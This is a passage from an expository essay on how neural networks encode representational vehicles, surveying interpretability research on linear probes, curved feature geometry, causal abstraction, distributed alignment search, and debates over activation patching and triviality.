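Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached at most about 75%.

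Arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t is +1. A weighted sum can add m and t but cannot multiply them, so a linear probe cannot recover colour from directions for m and t. A non-linear probe can multiply them. Its success showed that the activations contained information about colour, but the probe did some of the computation needed to extract it.

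The coding also makes sense given the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, not on their colours.

So the vehicle looked like a complicated region of activation space when the content was assumed to be "black", and like a direction when it was assumed to be "mine". Interventions alone did not settle which content was right. Li and colleagues edited the activations until their non-linear probe classified a disc as having changed colour, while Nanda and colleagues added a vector for "mine" or "yours". Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the first method, 0.10 with the second and 2.72 with no edit. Similar results from the two methods are to be expected, because at any given move,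 turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. The better evidence for "mine" is that it can be decoded with one weighted sum, and that some of the network's components attend only to moves by one of the two players, whichever colour that player has.

The board directions are only part of the mechanism, even in this case. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. It may use simpler cues once the board is nearly full. Still, the basic finding has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and found that all of them learned the board layout.

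### Onions, circles and curves

The Othello case shows that researchers can give up on directions too soon. But for some codes, no relabelling that researchers have tried has revealed directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of up to nine symbols. Such networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a single internal state. All the networks did the task well, the smallest with 95% accuracy and those with at least 128 units almost perfectly.

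The state at the end of the input had to hold every symbol and its position. Csordás and colleagues first supposed that each position had its own set of directions. If so, copying that part of the state from one sequence to another should change the symbol at that position alone. They then tried an "onion" code, in which every position uses the same vectors for symbols but at a different scale. To change a symbol under this code, one subtracts the old symbol's vector at the scale for its position and adds the new symbol's vector at the same scale. This is how often each kind of intervention produced the right output:

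| Units in the network | Separate directions for each position | Onion code |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

An onion state is similar to a decimal such as 0.37, which stores a 3 and a 7 at different scales on one line, and in which the 7 is easy to read only after removing the 3. The state is still a sum of vectors, so it fits part of the linear representation hypothesis. But the vectors for the same symbol at two positions point the same way, so the two vehicles can be distinguished only by the vectors' sizes. The largest networks pose a different puzzle, since both descriptions predict the effects of interventions on them well.

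Other contents need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. A single direction in the plane of the circle is not enough. If Monday is at the top, for example, height cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because they are at the same height.

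A circle has two coordinates, so it might be just two ordinary features. To rule out such cases, Engels and colleagues called a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, like different breeds of dog. By this test, the circles were largely irreducible. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also indicated that the models use the circles for problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues still regard the code as linear in one sense, because the circle lies in a flat plane and the model adds the circle's contribution to everything else in the layer. They propose keeping the formula but letting some of its terms be positions in a small subspace instead of amounts along a line.

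Lee and colleagues list further curved codes from 2025, including spirals for numbers in addition problems and for the elements of the periodic table. By 2026, researchers were fitting smooth curves through such points and moving activations along them. But if seven points lie on a ring, the shape alone cannot settle whether the places between them also represent something and so count as vehicles.

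Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early layer's activations around the weekday ring in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Each step had little effect near a day but a large effect between days, so the output changed in jumps. The gaps between days also did not seem to represent times of day. Phrases for early or late hours shifted the activations towards the neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

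In ordinary web text, the activations for each day of the week looked widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, seven separate groups remained.

This looks much like Shea's account of clusters, and the measurements resemble his suggestion to draw boundaries where a small movement sharply changes the later response. Directions also have a role, because when a sentence left the day less certain ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. The weekday vehicles therefore seem to be seven directions packed into a plane, with the distance along each varying with confidence. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. Some of the abruptness comes from the model's seven separate output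 words for days, and weekdays are a discrete set to begin with. A similar test on colour might find a continuous ring.

### Concepts in roles

Adding concept vectors together loses their order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts, so they have the same sum, although later layers need to tell them apart. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks use the tensor product to combine each concept (the filler) with its position in the structure (the role) before adding the results. The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's.

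Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). "Cats" as subject becomes (2, 1, 0, 0) and "dogs" as object becomes (0, 0, 1, 3). Leaving the verb aside, "cats chase dogs" is then (2, 1, 1, 3) and "dogs chase cats" is (1, 3, 2, 1). Adding the two word vectors without their roles would give (3, 4) for both sentences. A weighted sum can still be used to recover which word is the subject, so the argument from easy reading still applies.

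The plain sum could still work if "cats as subject" and "cats as object" had unrelated vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences in which any of 77 occupations could be the subject or the object. Unrelated vectors would require 154 entries, while the filler-role account needs 77 fillers and 2 roles. McCoy and colleagues also give a more direct argument against unrelated vectors. They fitted their equation to a model's activations using sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. That would be a coincidence if each pairing of word and role had an unrelated vector.

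Zhang and McCoy found that such equations could replace the activations of seven large language models with little change in the models' behaviour. They could also edit the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The fit is far from perfect. The equations captured over 90% of the variation in the activations of models built to summarise sentences, but for ordinary language models the figure was only guaranteed to exceed 60%.

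If this account is right, "cats" has a family of directions, one for each role, rather than a single one. The same rule generates them all from the same filler. The vehicles would then have something like the recombinable parts of a sentence. Hurley thought that only experiments could decide whether vehicles have such parts, and these experiments are some of the best evidence so far that they sometimes do.

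### The hypothesis in late 2026

Hardly anyone now defends the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. Barez and colleagues similarly treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The weak version is safe partly because it claims so little. Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute it, since its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some".

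They propose replacing it with claims about particular cases. Each claim would name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs, and state how accurately a linear map must recover the feature from that layer. Requiring the map to be linear restricts which causal models of a network one can accept. A separate claim, tested by interventions, would state that later layers use what the map recovers. In the Othello network, both claims hold for "mine", but the first fails for "black".

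It is still unclear why models represent some features as directions and not others. Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical arguments for linear codes apply to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. One clue comes from a 2025 study of how language models encode relations, in which Jack Merullo and colleagues found that relations between words that often appear together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, tended to have a linear form, while rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive, did not.

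## Vehicles as variables in a causal model of the network

Units, clusters and directions are geometric candidates for vehicles, and researchers find them by looking for a certain shape in activation space. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard start from the algorithm instead. They ask what it takes for a network to carry out a given series of steps, such as comparing two items, comparing two more, and then comparing the results. If a network carries out these steps, something in it corresponds to the result of each comparison, and they take that to be the vehicle, whatever its shape.

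### Causal models and interventions

Their main example is a task that psychologists have used since the 1980s to test abstract reasoning. A participant sees two pairs of items, say two shapes and two faces, and answers yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

The obvious algorithm is a small circuit whose variables are all 0 or 1. A₁ and A₂ stand for the shapes (1 for a diamond, 0 for a square), and A₃ and A₄ for the faces (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown). B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, B₂ is 1 if the faces match, and C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. We will call this the comparison circuit.

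The circuit is a causal model M = (V, F), where V is a set of variables and F contains a mechanism for computing each variable from others. A neural network is also a causal model, with units as its variables and weighted sums and ReLUs as its mechanisms. Run(M) stands for the values that all the variables take when we apply the mechanisms in order.

An intervention changes a mechanism. A hard intervention replaces it with a fixed value. For example, setting B₂ to 1 makes it independent of the faces, so C depends only on the shapes. Other interventions replace one mechanism with another, such as making B₂ equal 1 only if both faces smile. An interchange intervention, which machine-learning researchers also call activation patching, is a hard intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input.

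### A network small enough to work by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a hand-built network for the task, with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The units in the first hidden layer, H₁ to H₄, have these activations:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the shapes match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one is 1 and the other is 0. So p = h₁ + h₂ is 0 for matching shapes and 1 for different ones, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the faces. The second hidden layer calculates ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit gives these weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its activation is

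y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no.

| Shapes | Faces | p, q | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Different | Same | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Same | Different | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

The last two weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, the output for two mismatched pairs would be 1.98, and the answer would wrongly be no. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a larger version of the network whose formula also subtracts these terms.

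Three kinds of simplification turn the network into the comparison circuit. The first is to ignore the second hidden layer. The next is to merge H₁ and H₂ into one variable, B₁, and H₃ and H₄ into another, B₂. The last is to merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different" and (0, 0) counts as "same". In symbols, each circuit variable X has a set of units Π_X and a map π_X from the units' activations to X's values. For B₁, the set is {H₁, H₂}, and the map gives 1 when h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise.

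The simpler model is a constructive abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Let L be the network and H the circuit. Let τ turn a state of the network into a state of the circuit, and let ω turn an intervention on the network into one on the circuit. Then for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In words, intervening on the network and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the circuit.

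In one such test, the base input is (1, 0, 1, 1), in which the shapes differ and the faces match. The first hidden layer is in state (1, 0, 0, 0), and the answer is no. The source input is (1, 1, 0, 1), in which the shapes match and the faces differ, so the answer is again no. If we run the network on the base input but give H₁ and H₂ their activations from the source input, both 0, the whole layer is at 0, the output is 0 and the answer is yes. The circuit gives the same result, because B₁ takes the source's value of 1 and B₂ is still 1, so C is 1. Neither input gives a yes by itself, so the intervention cannot simply have copied the source's answer.

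Neither unit alone is enough to represent "the shapes match". On the base input (0, 1, 1, 1), h₁ is already 0 and h₂ is 1. Replacing only h₁ with its source value therefore leaves the answer at no, whereas setting B₁ to 1 in the circuit changes it to yes. The vehicle for "the shapes match" is the pair of units in the state (0, 0).

The map from units to variables should cover only states that some input produces. No input produces the state (1, 1), for instance, in which the two units are equal but the later layers would respond as they do to a mismatch. This restriction still leaves many tests. With three shapes, the version in *Causal Abstraction* has 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to replace both variables at once with values from two source inputs. A program confirmed that the network and the circuit agreed in every case.

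### Rotations and distributed alignment search

Training rarely produces such a tidy network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the difficulty with a network of two hidden units that works out whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden activations are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

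and its answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The obvious algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. To test whether H₁ is the variable for the first input, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm then has two 1s and gives "true". But the network has 0.60 from the source and 0.94 from the base, which add up to 1.54, and it gives "false".

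The hidden layer only rotates the plane of inputs by 20 degrees. If a researcher reverses the rotation, the first coordinate equals the first input and the second coordinate equals the second. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value and rotating the result forward again gives (0.60, 1.28). These add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true", as the algorithm requires. The hidden layer therefore contains both variables, but they do not lie along the units' axes.

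This is why Geiger, Harding and Icard add translation to their account. A translation is a one-to-one change of variables, so it redescribes the same system without losing information. A model H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if there is a translation τ, from some permitted class C, such that H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L). They then say that L implements H.

The choice of C determines what can be a vehicle. If C allows no change of variables, the vehicles are groups of units. If it allows rotations, they can also be directions or larger subspaces. The onion code in Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks requires a non-linear translation. If C allows every translation, nearly any algorithm that solves the task will fit the network.

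Distributed alignment search is a method for finding a suitable rotation. Researchers first choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions for each variable. For a base input b and a source input s, the method replaces the layer's activations with

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

Here R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the dimensions assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps the others. The rest of the network then runs on h′. The method compares the output with the one the algorithm gives under the matching intervention, and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the difference while the network's weights stay frozen. A later method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

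Geiger and colleagues tested the method on networks that had learned to do the same-or-different task perfectly, even on new items. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing would give about 50%. In the first hidden layer, the best rotation for the comparison circuit scored 100%. The best score from a search through groups of units was 60%, and the groups closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. In the third layer, no rotation scored above 53%, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

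A perfect score can still leave the content of a subspace unclear. Geiger and colleagues checked whether the subspace for "the first pair match" instead stored the items themselves, from which later layers could work out the match. They looked for a second rotation that would isolate the first item's identity within that subspace, but the best one scored only 51%. So the network seems to have represented whether the items were the same rather than which items they were.

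They ran the same check on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that scored 100% as a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But a second rotation could isolate the identity of a word within that subspace, with a score of up to 98%, so the subspace contained a pair of vehicles for words rather than a vehicle for entailment.

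Another control used untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. The method could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues found this reassuring, since trained networks of ordinary size scored well without so many extra units. But it also means that a flexible enough search can find a way to steer a network that has not learned the task.

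Perfect scores are rare in large language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on these models as aiming for approximate abstraction, in which the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of most interventions.

### A vehicle with no place in activation space

Some translations yield much stranger vehicles than directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the same-or-different task. It has a variable D₁ that is 1 if the shapes match, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. A second variable, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂.

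We can translate the shortcut circuit into the comparison circuit by setting B₁ equal to D₁ and B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Each state of one circuit then corresponds to exactly one state of the other, so the shortcut circuit implements the comparison circuit.

It is hard to say what in the shortcut circuit represents the shapes as matching. D₁ tracks whether they match but has no effect on the answer. D₂ affects the answer, but its value alone is not enough to determine whether the shapes match. Reproducing the effect of setting B₁ to 1 requires changing a mechanism in the circuit, not just the circuit's state. One has to fix D₁ at 1 and also give D₂ a new mechanism that ignores the shapes and checks only whether the faces match.

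Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the vehicle here cannot be a set of points in the circuit's state space. They suggest thinking of it in terms of the operation that sets B₁ to 1. The circuit represents the shapes as matching when this operation would not change its behaviour. This is true when the input contains two diamonds, because D₁ is already 1 and D₂ already depends only on whether the faces match.

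This stretches the idea of a vehicle considerably, because no later process could read a pattern of possible interventions, so the vehicle has no consumer. Baker and colleagues argue that information in a brain area, however convenient its format, may not count as a representation if it never reaches any other part of the system, and D₁ never does. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the shortcut circuit implements the comparison circuit in a minimal sense, since we can use the translation to control it. But they think we might reasonably refuse to explain the shortcut circuit's success by saying that it represents whether each pair matches.

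### Harding's three conditions

In 2023, Harding proposed three conditions for an internal state to represent a property in a given task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. In the hand-built network, H₃ and H₄ meet all three with respect to whether the faces match.

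The units carry information about whether the faces match, because they are in the state (0, 0) exactly when the faces match. The network uses this information, because replacing the units' activations changes the answer as the comparison circuit predicts. The units can also misrepresent. When the input is two diamonds and two smiling faces, the right answer is yes. If a researcher then sets h₃ to 1, the units are in a state for "different" although the faces match, and the answer changes to no.

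By contrast, neither variable in the shortcut circuit passes the test for whether the shapes match. D₁ meets the first condition but not the second, and D₂ carries no information about the shapes unless one also knows about the faces.

The test relies on the assumption that the inputs represent shapes and faces and the output represents an answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard state this assumption explicitly and leave aside how inputs and outputs get their contents. As in Shea's account of clusters, then, whatever fixes the contents of the inputs and outputs also helps to fix the contents of the states between them.

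*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third, that misrepresentation be possible. Harding included it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. The objection is that neither explains anything alone. The hand-built network supports this objection. If both pairs differ and a researcher sets all four units in the first hidden layer to 0, the network misrepresents both pairs as matching, but the two mistakes cancel and it still gives the right answer. However, we need the notion of misrepresentation to describe this case, so the objection works better against a simple link between misrepresentation and failure than against the third condition.

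### Errors and less exact models

So far, the only errors have come from a researcher's interference. A network that makes errors without interference is a harder case. Suppose training had left the weight from the fourth input to H₄ at 0 instead of 1. H₄ is then always 0, so a frown followed by a smile puts H₃ and H₄ in the state (0, 0), just as matching faces do. The network gives the wrong answer for four of the sixteen possible inputs. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents those faces as matching.

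However, another circuit describes the network better. In this rival circuit, B₂ is 0 only when the first face smiles and the second frowns. The comparison circuit correctly predicts the results of three quarters of the interchange interventions on H₃ and H₄, while the rival correctly predicts all of them. Strictly speaking, then, the network implements the rival. But under the rival, the state (0, 0) means "not a smile followed by a frown", which is true of a frown followed by a smile, so that case no longer counts as an error. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, because the most accurate causal model gives the state a gerrymandered content.

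Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some less accurate abstractions to more accurate ones. They suggest two possible grounds for this preference. First, a larger system might treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them, which would make the comparison circuit a kind of ideal towards which the network moves. Second, the comparison circuit is simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do next.

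Correction is a promising ground for identifying mistakes while a network is in training, but nothing corrects a finished network with frozen weights unless someone retrains it. Simplicity applies to finished networks too, but it seems to make a mistake depend on which description we find most useful, and in this example the rival circuit is only slightly more complicated. Baker and colleagues use a different standard. If faces matter more to an animal than objects that merely look like faces, a state that responds to both can misrepresent one of those objects as a face. Alternatively, one can count only information that a linear decoder could extract, and even the best linear decoder will make some mistakes.

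All of these proposals add something to the causal facts about the network. Causal abstraction can identify candidate vehicles and show their effects, but the most direct reason to call the damaged network's state an error would be a further fact about what the network is supposed to do.

### Whether patching can create what it seems to reveal

Most of the evidence in this approach comes from interchange interventions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these interventions can mislead when they replace only part of a layer's state. Their toy network has one input, x, and three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is also x. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input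 but would affect the output if it became active.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing the third unit's activation gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Replacing only the activation along (1, 1, 0), the diagonal between the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, differs between the two inputs, and the replacement along the diagonal uses that difference to change the normally dormant second unit, which does affect the output.

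Makelov and colleagues found what looked like the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model was completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that one block of ordinary units, between the components that send and receive this signal, played no significant part. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the signal in that block and another in the residual stream. They then replaced the activation along each direction with its value from a sentence in which the first two names were in the other order.

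A successful replacement makes the model favour the wrong name. A 100% fall in its preference for the right name means that, on average, it favours neither name.

| What they replaced | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
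| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the block had a sizeable effect, although replacing the whole block did not. Removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights cancel out eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect. The researchers concluded that the effect in the block was an illusion and the effect in the residual stream was genuine.

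In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that these are simply facts about distributed representations. They applied the test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides agree carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, using the remainder alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would wrongly count the third unit as an illusion.

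However, that calculation does not rescale the remainder, whereas Makelov and colleagues' method rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, the replacement gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection. The toy network does not support the test either, because the diagonal direction also passes. In a network with a single output, every direction that affects the output has the same remainder after rescaling.

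Wu and colleagues also pointed out that there are two ways to describe how the toy network copies its input. Makelov and colleagues accept something similar, since rotating the hidden layer gives the diagonal the role of the third unit. They think this is implausible for GPT-2, because it would require nearly every block between two communicating components to contain a pair of signals that cancel perfectly.

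Wu and colleagues read the 4.2% for GPT-2 as a failure to find any relevant structure, since the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the fall in preference is the better measure. Several components often share a signal, and three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

Neither side thinks that GPT-2 uses the direction in the block to do this task, so they disagree less about vehicles than the word "illusion" suggests. They differ over how to find out what the network uses. Harding's second condition supports Makelov and colleagues' caution, because it concerns what the network uses when it performs the task, and an effect on the output shows only what it could use. Joshi and colleagues compare cases like this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.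 In the toy network, the third unit and the diagonal are indistinguishable from the output alone, but a record of the hidden states shows the difference. Replacing either the third unit's activation or the diagonal produces states that no input produces, so the useful record is of ordinary runs, in which the third unit passes the signal on and the second unit is always silent.

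## Whether a network has one correct division into vehicles

With a single rotation, Makelov and colleagues' toy network can be described in two ways that place its signal in different locations. More complex changes of variables produce far more descriptions, and on some of them the same network runs a different algorithm. The choice of description also matters for function, because the things that could have the function differ from one description to another.

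### Triviality arguments

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised this problem by arguing that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, then almost everything implements almost every computation. For example, suppose a rock passes through four physical states, p₁ to p₄, as it warms in the sun, and a machine alternates between states A and B. If we map p₁ and p₃ to A, and p₂ and p₄ to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. We could match the rock to any other sequence of four states in the same way.

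*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that these arguments treated each computational state as an undivided whole and placed few constraints on the mapping. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that computational states have parts. Each part must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and these parts must affect one another as the computation requires. The rock does not meet this condition. Abstraction-under-translation, which explains implementation in terms of matching interventions, makes Chalmers's condition more precise, so it might seem safe from triviality.

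### The theorem

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered a network and an algorithm that perform the same task, and allowed any one-to-one relabelling of the activation patterns in each layer. They proved that, under five assumptions, some relabelling makes the network implement the algorithm, in the sense that every interchange intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. We therefore cannot safely infer a division into vehicles from the success of these interventions unless we restrict which relabellings are allowed.

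The first assumption is that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can. The second and third are that, at every layer, different inputs always produce different activations and each possible output is reachable from some activation pattern. The network must also have enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit and leave one spare in each layer. Finally, it must perform the task correctly.

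A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network reports whether two inputs are both 1, and its hidden layer has a different activation pattern for each of the four possible inputs. We can relabel these patterns with pairs of numbers:

| Input | New label for its activation pattern |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (4, 4) |

Either number in a label is enough to identify the input, so the first number can stand for any variable we like. We can let it stand for the first input, which is 1 when the number is 3 or 4. If we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and replace the base's first number with the source's, we get (3, 2), a label that no input produces. An algorithm that stores the first input and then checks whether both inputs are 1 should now output yes, because the stored value has become 1 and the second input is still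 1. We have not decided which activation pattern (3, 2) stands for, so we can choose one that makes the later layers output yes.

Another algorithm stores whether the inputs match, and answers yes if they match and the first is 1. For the same base and source, it stores "no match" and should answer no, so we choose a pattern that makes the later layers answer no. We can assign all 12 of these mixed labels to suit either algorithm. The relabelling therefore supplies most of the algorithm, since the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

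Some layers fail to keep inputs distinct, though. In the hand-built network for comparing shapes and faces, two diamonds and two squares both give H₁ and H₂ activations of 0, so no relabelling of that layer could recover which shape came first. A layer cannot contain a vehicle for information it has discarded, however permissive we are about mappings. But such complete loss may be unusual. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely discard nothing, if we ignore rounding. When they ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, no two produced the same hidden activations.

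### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable relabelling exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. The reversible network converts the activations into new variables, the researchers swap some of these, and running the reversible network backwards converts the result into activations again.

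They began with the same-or-different task, using networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. With rotations, the scores for the comparison circuit fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. This drop seemed to show where the network made its comparisons, but it disappeared with the more powerful non-linear maps, which scored close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

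The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink, and the algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names recur. Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. The theorem applies only to networks that can do the task, so it does not cover these untrained models.

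One algorithm for the same-or-different task copies the first item and computes the answer from the copy and the other three items. Its scores stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When the researchers trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on the training examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the experiments to show that the maps in the theorem are strikingly difficult to find. That is a fair conclusion for this algorithm, but the maps for the others were not especially hard to find.

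### Restricting the maps

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. The best evidence for doing so comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. Suppose A, B and C each stand for whether a different pair of items matches. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula, by intervening on designated units during training and rewarding the outputs that follow from the formula. A linear map then scored about 100% for that formula and about 75% for the other. In a network they trained to use the second formula, the scores were about 100% for the second and 65% for the first. Non-linear maps scored at or near 100% for both formulas in both networks.

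So linear maps can identify the right algorithm where non-linear ones cannot. One reason to expect this is that a later unit can read a linear code in one step. But a rule that allowed only linear maps would exclude the onion code, which predicted the effects of interventions on small recurrent networks far better than separate directions did. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can supply part of the solution. And researchers who assume linearity in order to find vehicles can't cite the results as evidence that vehicles are linear.

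A linear restriction may still allow more than one division of a network into vehicles. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a given network and causal model are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that two models can match exactly on the effects of interventions without this showing where in the network each variable is represented.

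Others would require the mapping to be natural but not necessarily linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard object that this requirement needs some motive beyond the usual interventionist one. If explaining a system means knowing how to change it, a gerrymandered map has no flaw, because it gives complete control and lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone.

One possible motive is robustness. In the first hidden layer of the network for the same-or-different task, the two closest activation patterns that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0006 apart, while the two closest that disagreed on at least one were about 0.011 apart. The layer preserved the identities of the items, but only in minute differences. Under the theorem, a difference of any size counts as information. Requiring a vehicle to survive small disturbances would give us a reason to reject maps that depend on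 such minute differences. Shea gave much the same reason for grouping nearby points into clusters.

Simplicity is another candidate. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. The map needed to find the algorithm became simpler as the model learned the task, so simplicity seems to reflect something about the network. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same dispute about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

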